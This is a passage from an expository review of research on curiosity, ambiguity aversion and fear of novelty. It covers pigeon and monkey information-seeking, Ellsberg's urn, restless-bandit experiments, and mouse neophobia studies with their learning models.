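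Another explanation is conditioned reinforcement. A signal that reliably comes before food becomes rewarding in itself, and pigeons choose the option with the most attractive signal, largely regardless of how often it appears. Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* by making the good signal rarer. One option led either to a signal for certain food or to a blackout and no food, while the other always led to a signal for a 50% chance of food. Pigeons strongly preferred the first option when its food signal appeared on half of trials. They still preferred it when the signal appeared on 25% and then 12.5% of trials, although at 12.5% it gave them only a quarter as much food as the other option.

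Conditioned reinforcement does not easily explain why a pigeon would choose food half the time over food every time when both options can lead to a signal that food is certain. It is even harder to explain why this preference would grow as the wait for food gets longer. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story and colleagues, 2016) discusses an experiment in which four pigeons tended to favour the 50% option more as the wait grew, although the birds varied a great deal.

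To explain the macaques' behavior, conditioned reinforcement also needs the assumption that the signal for a big drink counts for disproportionately more than the signal for a small one, because otherwise the two should average out. An animal that weighs rewards this unevenly should also like gambling. In the 2024 experiments, however, both species valued information more when it resolved more uncertainty, although most people avoided risk and most of the monkeys sought it.

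Iigaya and colleagues offer an explanation based on savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to something good, and dread, its unpleasant counterpart. Savouring alone does not explain the monkeys' preference, because the animal has the same reward to look forward to whichever target it chooses. Iigaya and colleagues add that a surprising signal intensifies anticipation. In simplified form, the value of a signal is

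value of the reward + η × value of anticipation, where η = η₀ + c|δ|

η is the weight on anticipation, η₀ is its ordinary level, δ is the prediction error that the signal causes, and c is how strongly surprise increases the weight.

Suppose food is worth 10 to a pigeon and ordinary anticipation during a long wait adds 4. Certain food brings no surprise, so that option is worth 14. When the chance of food is 50%, a signal that food is coming is a pleasant surprise. If the surprise makes anticipation five times as strong, the signal is worth 10 + 20 = 30. It appears half the time, so the option is worth 15, and the pigeon prefers it. If the wait is short and ordinary anticipation adds only 1, certain food is worth 11 and the 50% option only 7.5, so the pigeon takes the certain food. This example leaves out the discounting of delayed rewards, which should reverse the preference again when the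 wait becomes very long. Iigaya and colleagues note that experiments with real rewards have not shown this second reversal.

This explanation can also account for people who avoid bad news, since learning of a loss early would intensify dread. But Bennett and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred early to late information about an electric shock they could not avoid. Dread should have made them prefer late information, unless relief on the shock-free trials made up for it. Iigaya and colleagues assume that pigeons feel no dread when a signal means no food, because changing the wait after that signal did not affect the birds' choices. Human participants in their experiment, however, disliked missing a reward as much as they liked getting one. The model therefore needs different assumptions for pigeons and humans.

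Brain recordings have not settled whether people seek such information to reduce uncertainty or because it boosts anticipation. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking*, which recorded electrical activity at people's scalps, found responses that either account could explain. More than one motive is probably involved. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026) describes rats that strongly preferred an informative option but pursued signals of food more readily than equally informative signals of no food. It also notes that goldfish track rewards but are not drawn to information for its own sake.

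### Mistaking curiosity for a plan

These findings make exploration experiments harder to interpret. Comparing short and long games in the Horizon Task rules out a liking for information as the explanation only if that liking is equally strong in both. If people dislike uncertainty more the longer it lasts, as in Bennett and colleagues' model, a player with six choices ahead has more reason to resolve it early. Her preference for the lesser-known machine would then grow with the horizon even if she never worked out how the information could earn her points.

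*Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information in the human brain* tried to separate the two motives in a similar game of forced and free choices. The researchers calculated how many future points an ideal learner would gain from exploring each option, separately from how much information the option offered. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, reflected both the usefulness of information and its value apart from any use, so activity there during a bandit game is not enough to show that someone is planning ahead.

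Advance news can also affect choices that don't seem to be about information. *The availability of non-instrumental information increases risky decision-making* reports that people take more risks when they can learn the result early. An experimenter who overlooked this might conclude that people liked the gamble itself. *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (2024) raises the possibility that pleasant advance news also makes people misremember how well an option pays.

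The losses from the two motives also build up differently. A rule such as UCB1 chooses the worse options less often as it learns each option's average reward. The pigeons had already learned how often each option gave food. The colours told them the result of the current trial, but the next result was uncertain again. A pigeon that always takes the option with the announcement keeps losing an average of 0.3 of a meal per choice, or 300 meals over 1,000 choices.

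## Ellsberg's urn, and urns that can be sampled

Players in the slot-machine games tended to favour the machine they knew less about, but many people who get only one bet prefer known odds. The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg showed that this preference is hard to reconcile with any consistent belief about the odds.

Ellsberg's urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, but the player does not know how many of each. Kim and Takahashi (2018) describe the usual version in *Performance in Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks in Relation to Ambiguity-Preference*. The player chooses between gambles A and B, and then between C and D for another draw from the same urn.

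| Gamble | Pays $100 if the ball is | Winning balls out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 30 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 60 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 30 and 90 |
| D | Black or yellow | 60 |

People tend to choose A and D, the gambles with known odds. If a player's choices reflect some belief about the urn, she assigns probabilities r, b and y to drawing red, black and yellow. Preferring A to B then implies r > b. But preferring D to C implies b + y > r + y, and so b > r, which contradicts her first choice.

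Her attitude to risk cannot justify choosing both A and D. Every gamble pays either $100 or nothing, so she need only pick the one more likely to pay. Suspicion of the experimenter cannot justify it either. If she thinks the experimenter put in only 20 black balls and 40 yellow ones, A is the right choice, with 30 winning balls against 20 for B, but C is also right, with 70 against 60 for D.

Gambles C and D are A and B with an extra $100 if the ball is yellow. Leonard Savage, who wrote the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, held that a result common to two gambles should not affect the choice between them. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's axioms here. He wrote that one cannot infer meaningful probabilities from their choices, yet they choose deliberately and in an orderly way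 that a simple rule can describe.

### Judging a gamble by its worst odds

One such rule is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised in 1989. The player keeps a whole set of plausible odds instead of one best estimate. She works out what each gamble is worth under each of them, takes the lowest figure as the gamble's value, and chooses the gamble with the highest value:

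value of a gamble = the minimum, over all plausible odds p, of its expected utility under p

Suppose she treats every possible mix of black and yellow as plausible and values money in proportion to its amount. A is worth $33 and D $67, whatever the mix. B is worth nothing, because there may be no black balls, and C is worth $33, because there may be no yellow ones. She therefore picks A and D. The rule avoids the contradiction because it values B as if the urn had no black balls and C as if it had no yellow ones, whereas someone with a single set of beliefs would have to use the same urn for both.

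The rule is hard to believe when taken this far, because it implies that the player would rather bet on a single winning ball in 90 than on black. A narrower set gives the same choices without that consequence. If she is sure that between 20 and 40 balls are black, B is worth $22 and C $56, and she still prefers A and D.

Some groups of adults do not show strong ambiguity aversion. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the odds at which people became indifferent between Ellsberg's risky and ambiguous bets, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. In *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, brain scans showed the usual responses to ambiguity, but participants' choices showed no overall aversion to it.

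Sampling should shrink the set of plausible odds. Suppose the player watches 90 draws, with the ball put back each time, and 30 are black. If she counts as plausible any number within two standard errors of her estimate, the urn could hold between about 21 and 39 black balls, and B is worth $23. After 900 draws with the same proportion of black, B is worth about $30, close to A's $33. A cautious player who samples enough therefore becomes nearly indifferent between A and B.

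This suggests that ambiguity aversion is a one-shot effect that vanishes when information is useful, which would reconcile the urn results with the slot machine results. The claim combines two ideas that need separate tests. Aversion may fade because people have learned the odds, so no ambiguity remains. Or people may stop avoiding an option while its odds are still unknown, because trying it will teach them something. The Horizon Task favours the second idea, since players choose the lesser-known machine more often when they have more choices ahead.

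### Monkeys, apes and children

Explanations of ambiguity aversion often appeal to human traits, such as language, self-justification or the wish to avoid looking foolish. In *Ambiguity Aversion in Rhesus Macaques*, Hayden, Heilbronner and Platt (2010) tested whether monkeys show it too. They trained four monkeys to choose between gambles for large or small amounts of juice, with the odds shown, then occasionally added options with ambiguous odds. They found that the monkeys reliably preferred known odds, even when this earned them less juice, and that the preference grew with the degree of ambiguity.

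According to Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, rhesus macaques strongly prefer risky rewards to safe ones of similar average value, partly because the stakes are tiny and the choices are repeated rapidly. General timidity therefore does not explain their aversion to ambiguity. The comparison with people is loose, though. *The description–experience gap* points out that monkeys can't be told the odds, so they have to learn what each cue means from the juice that follows. They may therefore avoid an ambiguous cue partly because it has no history of reward.

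The monkeys' aversion gradually declined as they learned how often the ambiguous options gave a reward. A similar change seems to happen in apes. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos distinguish between risk and ambiguity*, Rosati and Hare offered apes a choice between a food they liked moderately and a gamble on other food. According to a summary on the blog Cogsci.nl, the animals could see the two possible prizes on some trials but not on others. They chose the sure option more often when they could not see the prizes, but this effect had disappeared by the second session.

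Both declines support only the first idea, because the animals stopped avoiding the option as they learned what rewards it gave. Neither result shows an animal choosing an option because its odds were unknown. Outside such gambles, macaques that lack information about a situation tend to explore unknown options or look for information, according to *Freely foraging macaques value information in ambiguous terrains*.

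Young children show little of the ambiguity aversion seen in adults. Li, Brannon and Huettel (2015), in *Children do not exhibit ambiguity aversion despite intact familiarity bias*, compared children aged 8 and 9 with adults aged 19 to 27. On three separate measures, only the adults avoided unknown odds. The children still had a bias towards the familiar, so familiarity bias can occur without ambiguity aversion. Later work by some of the same researchers found no ambiguity aversion in children as young as five. The lack of a preference is hard to interpret, however, because a child who makes little use of stated odds would also treat gambles with known and unknown odds alike.

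### Machines whose odds jump

A better test of the one-shot claim uses repeated choices with real losses, in which information helps with later choices until it goes out of date. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, analysed about 500 choices by each of 62 people in a board game whose six locations worked as slot machines. On each play, a blue machine could win the player 1 Swiss franc, lose them 1 franc or do nothing, and a red machine could win or lose them 2 francs or do nothing.

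Computer scientists call this a restless bandit, because the odds change while the player is learning them. All the machines of one colour changed at once without notice, so that a machine that had been winning on average began to lose, or the reverse. The chance of a change was 1 in 16 per play for blue and 1 in 4 for red. Players knew changes would happen and that red was more likely to change, but not how often or when.

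The design separates two reasons for being unsure of a machine. Estimation uncertainty, which is the same thing as ambiguity, is how poorly the player knows the machine's odds. Unexpected uncertainty is the chance that the odds have just jumped. The researchers modeled a player who updates her estimates after each result and forgets old results when she suspects a jump. They then compared three versions of the model, which added estimation uncertainty to each machine's value as an exploration bonus, subtracted it as a penalty, or made no adjustment. The penalty version described people's choices best and the bonus version worst. The penalty version was also best in a repeat of the experiment with 30 new participants.

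Having 500 chances to use what they learned had not cured these people of ambiguity aversion. A reanalysis of the same choices showed that they were also curious. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, kept the penalty and added a bonus for machines that had probably changed. After a play on one colour, the two other machines of that colour are worth

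estimated payoff − estimation uncertainty + chance of a recent jump

while the machine just played loses the last amount instead of gaining it.

Suppose a red machine with an estimated payoff of 0.5 has just produced a surprising loss, and the player now thinks an 80% chance exists that red has changed. If her estimation uncertainty is 0.6 for every red machine, the one she just played is worth 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.9. Another red machine with an estimate of 0.3 is worth 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.5, so she moves to it. In a calm stretch, with a 10% chance of a jump and an uncertainty of only 0.2 about the machine she has been playing, that machine is worth 0.2 and the other −0.2, so she stays. (The numbers are invented.)

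A model with only the jump bonus fitted better than one with only the penalty for 95% of players, and a model with both fitted better than the jump bonus alone for 82%. This agrees in direction with Piray's proof that exploration is more valuable when payouts change faster, although the experiment did not test his companion claim about noise.

Habit is a possible confound, because someone who tends to repeat her last choice will also favour machines she knows well. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts report that the penalty survived when their models allowed for such repetition. They explain the results as a conflict between curiosity and caution. They suggest that caution was weak in an earlier experiment by Michael Frank and colleagues, which found people exploring the least-known options, because players there could not lose much. The two tasks differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot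 show whether the size of the losses caused the difference.

The penalty also raised earnings in simulation. Over 500 games of 500 plays, a program that subtracted estimation uncertainty earned more than one that added it and one that ignored it, and a program that combined the penalty with the jump bonus earned the most. Kim and Takahashi's simulations mostly gave the opposite result. Their programs made 1,000 plays on two machines, one paying a constant one-third and the other paying amounts that varied around a fixed average. An optimistic program related to UCB1 did better than a version with the sign of its bonus reversed, except when the varying machine paid less on average and its payoffs hardly varied.

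The disagreement most likely arises because information stays useful for different lengths of time. The payouts of red machines in the board game jumped every four plays on average, so a player who used three plays to sample all of them would soon have to start again. In the other simulation, what a player learned stayed useful for the whole game. Kim and Takahashi also represent ambiguity by the spread of payouts, which they concede may amount to risk. Still, exploring the unknown is worthwhile only if the information stays useful long enough to make up for what people give up to get it.

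People also have to know that there is something to learn. In another part of the 2011 work, the researchers told 43 people only the rules of the board game and told 32 others everything except that the odds could jump. Most did not notice the jumps, and the model of a player who tracks uncertainty no longer described their choices better than a simple rule that adjusts each machine's value after every result. One participant who had a run of losses recalled having "tried to be rational and stay since it was the good one".

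### Averages that hide opposite habits

Group averages can suggest that uncertainty hardly matters when it matters to most individuals. Researchers analysed the choices of 56 people in a game with two machines whose average payouts shifted abruptly. The game mixed forced plays with free ones so that the better machine was not always the better-known one. On average, people avoided the more uncertain machine very slightly, but individuals ranged from seeking it to avoiding it. Their tendencies were moderately consistent between sessions on different days, with a correlation of 0.49, which random error would not produce.

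In the same data, expected reward and a habit of repeating the last choice predicted people's choices far better than the difference in uncertainty did. Removing expected reward from the model lowered the average probability it gave to the actual choice by about 7 percentage points, and removing repetition lowered it by about 6, compared with 0.1 for the difference in uncertainty. Leaving out habits such as repetition also distorted the estimated effect of uncertainty. An experiment that finds no average preference for or against uncertainty may therefore have sampled a mixture of people who seek it and people who avoid it, and an apparent preference may instead reflect a habit.

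### Four tables and eight decks

In the board game, an unknown machine could cost money, so caution about losses might explain why people avoided it. That explanation does not apply to the card game of Abir and colleagues, in which players learned which of two decks on each of four tables held more of a given colour. On each turn, players chose between two of the tables and turned over a card from one of the chosen table's decks, which showed one of two colours. Exploration ended at a random point, after at least 10 cards and on average a little over 50. The game then announced which colour was valuable, and players earned 25 cents for each table they judged correctly. No card could signal a loss during exploration, because players did not yet know which colour would pay.

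The 194 participants played up to 22 rounds over four online sessions. The researchers compared three rules for choosing a table: pick the one whose next card should teach the most, the one the player is least sure about, or the one with the fewest cards turned so far. The second rule predicted choices best. People tended to do the opposite of the third, since they returned to tables whose decks were hard to tell apart and so saw more cards there. People were therefore tracking how unsure they were and not only how often they had looked, a distinction the Horizon Task leaves unresolved.

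The researchers measured uncertainty about each table as

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability, for an ideal observer of the same cards, that the first deck holds more of a given colour. The result is in units called nats. It is 0 for someone who is certain and 0.69 for someone who has no idea, so two tables together can reach 1.39. Below a combined 1.28 nats, players favoured the table they were less sure about. Above it, they favoured the better-known one. The estimate of the threshold was precise, with a 95% interval from 1.27 to 1.29, and 21.58% of trials lay above it.

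After one card from one deck, an ideal observer is two-thirds confident about that table, which leaves 0.64 nats of uncertainty. Two tables in that state add up to 1.27 nats, just under the threshold, while one such table and an untouched one add up to 1.33, which is over it. Avoidance therefore begins when the player knows almost nothing about both tables, either because she has turned few cards or because the cards have cancelled out.

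Avoiding the less-known table loses little information at that point. In the example, a card from the second deck of the started table would reduce uncertainty by about 0.065 nats on average, and a first card from the untouched table by 0.057. So some of what looks like avoidance could be sensible sampling, although this is only one situation, and Abir and colleagues treat avoidance in general as a loss of information.

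The researchers have only indirect evidence for their own explanation, the mental effort of such choices. Players who deliberated longer learned more, so good exploration takes effort. The researchers could not test whether avoidance saved time, because high uncertainty also makes a choice harder and the two effects cannot be separated. Instead they looked at how often people chose the same table again. These repeat choices were faster and depended less on uncertainty, and people who repeated more also avoided uncertainty more.

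Difficulty alone does not seem to cause avoidance. When players had begun to forget both tables after not visiting them for a while, their choices became more random but did not shift towards the better-known table. The effect of avoidance on learning is less clear. Players who avoided more did better at the test, but they also approached uncertainty more at other times. Among players with equal tendencies to approach, those who avoided more did worse. High uncertainty also came mostly early in a round. The avoidance pattern held when the researchers adjusted for the turn number, but they did not vary uncertainty independently of time.

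This seriously challenges the claim that avoidance vanishes when information is useful, because the cards offered only information and people still avoided the less-known table on a fifth of their choices. But this avoidance differs from the kind Ellsberg described, since the player has no bad odds to fear and a card or two can take her back below the threshold.

### When learning requires a bet

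With Ellsberg's urn, players see the colour of every ball drawn, whichever gamble they took, so even a cautious player who always bets on red learns how many balls are black. People learn about most other unknowns, such as slot machines, unfamiliar foods and strangers, only through direct experience. Aversion to these can therefore last indefinitely, however useful the information would be, as with the pessimistic gambler who gives up on an arm she underrates.

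Liquin and Gopnik (2022) built such a trap in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*. Participants decided which wooden blocks to place on a "zaff machine", where some blocks earned a reward and others led to a loss. Each block was black or white and had spots or stripes. Only one combination, such as white with stripes, was bad, but someone who lost on a white striped block might conclude that all striped blocks were bad and never try a black striped one. Adults tended to fall into the trap and learn too simple a rule. Children aged 4 to 7 tried more blocks and learned the real rule more often.

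Children and adults both predicted that a block resembling a costly one would be costly too, but the children tried it anyway. When the researchers gave adults the kind of evidence children had collected, the adults learned like children, and children who saw adult-like evidence learned like adults. The difference in learning therefore came mostly from the children's greater willingness to risk a loss for information. Their curiosity also had a drawback, since even after learning the rule they collected rewards less efficiently than adults.

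## Mice and a new object: fear of novelty

Adults who never tried a black striped block on the zaff machine missed a few rewards, but an animal that meets something unfamiliar may risk injury or death. Szabo and Ringler (2022), in *Fear of the new*, explain that animals generally err on the side of caution because approaching a dangerous object can kill them, while avoiding a harmless one loses them an opportunity.

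### Measuring neophobia

Szabo and Ringler tested 22 captive-bred tokay geckos for neophobia in the usual way, by offering them food beside a strange object. An experimenter held a cricket in long forceps a few centimetres from the gecko's snout for up to a minute. On some trials the gecko saw only the cricket. On others it also saw either a plastic leaf that had been in its enclosure for five days or a new object, a piece of egg carton or cardboard tube. The leaf was a control, because any object beside the food might slow an animal down, and only an extra delay beside the new object counts as neophobia. The geckos hesitated to feed near objects, attack unfamiliar prey and enter a new space.

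When a second observer scored some of the same videos, the two observers agreed closely on how long a gecko took from noticing the cricket to first striking at it (a correlation of 0.92) but poorly on the length of its last stare before the strike (0.36), so the stare times are less reliable.

Hunger is a more serious problem, because a timid animal that has not eaten all day and a bold one that has just eaten may take equally long to start feeding. *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* cites a study that found no neophobia in wild rats, and suggests that the food on offer may have outweighed their fear. Tests without food are also hard to interpret, because an animal that is slow to enter a new area may be frightened or may just have little wish to explore. According to Szabo and Ringler, animals typically show more neophobia in a familiar place than in an unfamiliar one, so a test in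 an unfamiliar laboratory cage could make them look bolder than they are.

Tame animals may be bold because of how they live or because of how people have bred them. A few experiments have compared domesticated rats and birds with wild ones raised in captivity under the same conditions. The domesticated animals were still less neophobic, which points to an inherited difference. A bold animal is less likely to be harmed by its mistakes in a cage than in the wild.

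### Differences between species and populations

Animals from places with many predators are typically more neophobic, while birds in cities and at the edge of an invading population's range are generally less so, although there are exceptions. Szabo and Ringler also report that juveniles are less neophobic than adults, that the sexes rarely differ, and that neophobia varies among species with diet, place in the food chain and tendency to migrate or move into new habitats. In a comparison of ten species of the crow family, social surroundings also influenced how birds responded to novelty.

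Such comparisons show where neophobia is common but seldom explain why. An experiment with fish gives better evidence that neophobia is useful. Fish that were exposed to signs of predators early in life, while in captivity, survived better after release into the wild.

*A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* attributes these differences to fear generalisation, in which an animal harmed by one thing comes to fear others like it. On this account, an animal never meets anything wholly new. It compares each new object with past experience, much as people see faces or moths in an inkblot, and hesitates if the object resembles something it already fears. Its neophobia then depends on its bad experiences, how readily it generalises from them, its innate fears, and the good experiences that have taught it to ignore some of them.

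Researchers could separate these causes by experiment. Suppose country birds are more neophobic than city birds of the same species. If chicks from both populations still differ after growing up in the same laboratory, inborn fears are probably the cause. If they do not, researchers can frighten both groups. A larger increase in neophobia among the country birds would suggest that they generalise more readily. If both groups respond alike, the difference in the wild probably came from the birds' experiences. The model is a proposal based on earlier studies, and it leaves out motives such as hunger. It suggests where an animal's hazard prior comes from, which is its belief about how dangerous something is before it has any experience of it.

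### A toy in the corner of the arena

Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022), in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, studied what mice do after first approaching a new object. They let each mouse explore an empty 60-centimetre square arena for 25 minutes on two consecutive days. Then they taped a toy, usually a plastic building brick, to the floor near one corner and gave the mouse 25 minutes with it every day for at least four days. Before each session they dipped the toy in the mice's used bedding, so it probably smelled familiar even when it looked strange. The arena contained no food or danger, and the mouse could avoid the toy.

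Software tracked each mouse's nose, ears and the base of its tail on video. A visit began when the nose or tail came within 7 centimetres of the object's centre. The researchers called a visit "tail-behind" if the nose stayed closer to the object than the tail throughout, and "tail-exposed" if the tail was closer at any point. They interpreted tail-behind visits as risk assessment and tail-exposed visits as engagement with the object.

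All 26 mice kept their tails behind them at first. Some began to expose their tails during the first day, while others never did so in an entire session. A test that recorded only how soon a mouse first approached could have missed this difference. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated with the time it spent there on the second (0.87) and fourth (0.66) days. Time spent in the same corner before the object arrived did not reliably predict either, so a liking for the corner does not explain the result. All the mice came from one inbred strain, which makes genetic differences an unlikely explanation too.

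A second comparison separated the effect of an object being new from the effect of it being unexpected. Nine mice had already spent several half-hour sessions with the toy in their home cages, and nine others had seen a different object there. When the toy appeared in the arena, both groups began with tail-behind visits, but the mice that knew the toy soon switched to tail-exposed visits and spent more time near it. Akiti and colleagues conclude that finding something unexpected triggers the initial caution, while the newness of the object holds back engagement.

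### Dopamine at the back of the striatum

The striatum is a deep brain structure that helps animals choose actions and learn from the results. Much of the dopamine that reaches it signals reward. But in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum in mice*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) found that dopamine in its rearmost part, the tail, responded strongly to several kinds of new cues. Dopamine in the lower front part, the ventral striatum, did not respond to a new cue until the mice had learned that it came with a reward.

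Akiti and colleagues used a toxin to kill the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum in 17 mice, and gave 17 others an injection without the toxin. Mice without these neurons spent more time near the new object and exposed their tails more often. They still began with tail-behind visits, so this dopamine cannot be the only source of caution. It seems mainly to discourage mice from moving on to closer contact later. In a finer analysis of posture, the mice without these neurons also made fewer of the characteristic cautious approaches and retreats.

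The researchers then measured dopamine release in the tail of the striatum in 15 intact mice. It rose when a mouse was closest to the object and about to turn back. Mice with larger responses spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. But once a mouse had begun making tail-exposed visits, its dopamine responses were about the same on visits with and without tail exposure. The signal therefore seems more likely to contribute to learning than to trigger a retreat.

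Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, had 24 thirsty mice leave a shelter to fetch water across an arena. In some sessions, an object the researchers called a monster stood at the far end. When a mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster charged back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to its shelter. The monster never caused pain.

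Every mouse crossed the line the first time, and most then fled without drinking. As the first day went on, they increasingly turned back before the monster moved. Over later days they reached the water more often but still returned home faster than in sessions without the monster, so they had probably learned to act despite the threat while still expecting it. A motionless monster did not deter them much unless they had already seen it charge. Novelty alone therefore deterred thirsty mice only weakly, which supports the worry about hunger in feeding tests.

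Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged but not when the mice received water. It rose more for a big monster than for a small one, although that comparison used only three mice for each size. Among 19 recorded mice, those with larger dopamine responses avoided the monster more (correlation of 0.69). Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues conclude that this dopamine promotes avoidance even when the mouse loses water as a result. One group of neurons in the region promoted avoidance, and an opposing group helped the mice overcome it.

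Dopamine does not make animals afraid of novelty in general. In *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons*, Shan, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that aged mice explored new objects and unfamiliar mice less than young mice did, and that their midbrain dopamine neurons fired more slowly. The researchers concluded that the slower firing caused the decline in exploration. In people, *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* links the ventral striatum to a novelty bonus, a higher starting value for pictures that participants had not seen before. The brain can apparently give a new thing separate starting values for reward and threat.

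### Fear that grows before it fades

Akiti and colleagues built a learning model on this idea. In the model, the mouse assigns a new object a default level of threat, which depends on how physically striking the object is, for example its size or loudness. They reason that an animal cannot rely on outcomes to learn about every danger, because death or serious injury prevents further learning. Experience then corrects the default, just as prediction errors correct expectations of reward.

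A simplified version with invented numbers shows how harmless visits can at first make a mouse more afraid. Suppose the object has a threat value of 10 and the area around it a value of 0. After each visit, the mouse lowers the object's value by a tenth, because nothing bad has happened. It also moves the area's value a tenth of the way towards the object's value before the visit. The area's value rises to 1 after one visit, 3.3 after five and 3.9 after nine, and then declines towards zero.

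If the mouse stays away whenever the surrounding area's value exceeds 3, it stops coming after its fifth visit, although 19 visits would have brought the value back below 3. A mouse that gives the object a starting value of only 5 never rates the surrounding area above 2, so it keeps visiting until its fear is gone. A moderate difference in starting value can therefore lead to a lasting difference in behaviour.

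The full model also includes the mouse's uncertainty about the threat. High uncertainty makes the mouse cautious even when its best estimate of the danger is low, which explains its brief tail-behind visits to a familiar toy in an unexpected place.

### A predator that never arrives

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, explained the behaviour of the same 26 mice differently. In their model the mouse plans ahead, weighing what it might gain from the object against the chance that a predator will catch it there. They sorted the mice into three groups and fitted the model to each mouse separately.

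| Group | Mice | Behaviour | Typical fitted belief about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Switched to tail-exposed visits, then spent less time at the object | Long visits are fairly safe, and the belief changes easily |
| Intermediate | 5 | Switched to tail-exposed visits and did not cut back | Between the other two |
| Timid | 9 | Never exposed their tails, but kept making cautious visits | Long visits are dangerous, and the belief changes slowly |

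The simulated mouse moves between the object and a "nest", which stands for everywhere away from the object. It can stay at the object for two, three or four turns. Before leaving the nest, it chooses a cautious or a confident approach. A confident approach yields more information per turn, but the mouse is more likely to die if a predator detects it.

The imagined danger rises with each turn at the object, as if a predator were gradually noticing the mouse, and starts afresh after the mouse goes home. The chance of detection on the second, third and fourth turns is

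h₂ = θ₂

h₃ = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃)

h₄ = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃)(1 − θ₄)

where each θ is the extra danger that a turn adds. The first turn is safe. If θ₂ is 0.25 and the other two are 0.2, the chance of detection is 25% on the second turn, 40% on the third and 52% on the fourth. Because θ₂ appears in all three lines, a mouse that survives short visits also becomes less afraid of long ones. This is how the model produces visits that lengthen with experience.

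The mouse does not know the values of θ and revises its beliefs after every safe visit. The more firmly it holds them, the more slowly they change. Suppose two mice both begin by putting θ₂ at 25%. One holds the belief loosely, as if it had seen a predator on 1 of 4 earlier visits, and the other holds it firmly, as if it had seen one on 10 of 40. After ten safe two-turn visits, the first mouse has seen a predator on 1 of 14 and puts θ₂ at 7%, while the second has seen one on 10 of 50 and still puts it at 20%. In Shen and Dayan's fits, brave and timid mice began with similar estimates of the danger on the second turn (0.22 and 0.28 on average), but the timid ones held their beliefs more firmly and expected more danger from longer visits.

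Something must also attract the mouse to an object that never rewards it. Shen and Dayan give it an exploration bonus that it draws from a limited pool. On each turn at the object the mouse collects a share of what remains, and the pool refills slowly, as if the mouse were forgetting what it had learned or suspected that the object might have changed:

next pool = (1 − share collected) × current pool + refill, up to the starting amount

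A confident approach uses up the bonus pool faster. Once the pool is low, the mouse waits in the nest until the bonus again outweighs the danger. This explains why brave mice cut back their approaches and why timid mice kept returning occasionally. The bonus works like the one in UCB1, so the model combines optimism about what the object might offer with pessimism about the danger nearby.

### Self-censoring

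In this model, each safe visit reduces both a mouse's fear and its reason to visit. Suppose each turn at the object uses up a twentieth of the remaining pool and nothing refills it. After ten two-turn visits, 36% of the pool is left. By then, a mouse with loose beliefs has lowered its estimate of θ₂ to 29% of the original, so its fear has fallen further than its curiosity. A mouse with firm beliefs has lowered its estimate only to 80%, and has lost interest before losing its fear.

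A timid mouse makes only short, cautious visits to the object because it believes that long ones are dangerous. Short visits teach it little about long ones, so the belief persists even though the arena has no predator. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. The adults in the zaff experiment failed to learn for a similar reason, but they avoided particular blocks altogether, whereas a timid mouse keeps visiting the object.

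In both models, a mouse's caution keeps it from learning more about the object. In Akiti and colleagues' model, the mouse becomes more afraid over its early visits and then stops visiting. In Shen and Dayan's model, the mouse's belief that the object is dangerous only ever weakens, but its attraction to the object fades faster. Shen and Dayan's model better fits the timid mice's occasional return visits. Akiti and colleagues' model fits the dopamine experiments more directly, although Shen and Dayan suggest that dopamine in the tail of the striatum could set the hazard prior or the expected cost of an attack.

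The simulated mouse never meets a predator, so Shen and Dayan predict that even the most timid mice would eventually approach the object confidently, perhaps after a very long time. Forcing them to stay near it should speed this up. The experiment was too short to test the first prediction. We also cannot tell from it whether the timid mice were wrong to be careful, because nothing in the arena could hurt the bold mice.

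### Caution in the objective

A mouse may also be cautious because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes, however likely it thinks they are. Shen and Dayan represent this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst fraction of possible outcomes, whereas an ordinary decision-maker maximises the average of all outcomes.

A gamble has 100 equally likely outcomes, 90 worth +1 and 10 worth −5. Its average is (90 − 50) / 100 = 0.4, so it looks worth taking if refusing is worth 0. The worst fifth of outcomes, ten of −5 and ten of +1, averages (−50 + 10) / 20 = −2, so someone who judges by the worst fifth refuses. The fraction of worst outcomes counted, α, sets the degree of caution. A chooser with α = 1 counts every outcome and values the gamble at 0.4, while one with α = 0.1 counts only the losses and values it at −5.

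In the model, a mouse with a low α applies this rule at every step of its planning. Long, confident visits look worse to such a mouse because it gives more weight to the rare outcome in which a predator catches it. The fitted values of α were lower on average for timid mice than for brave ones.

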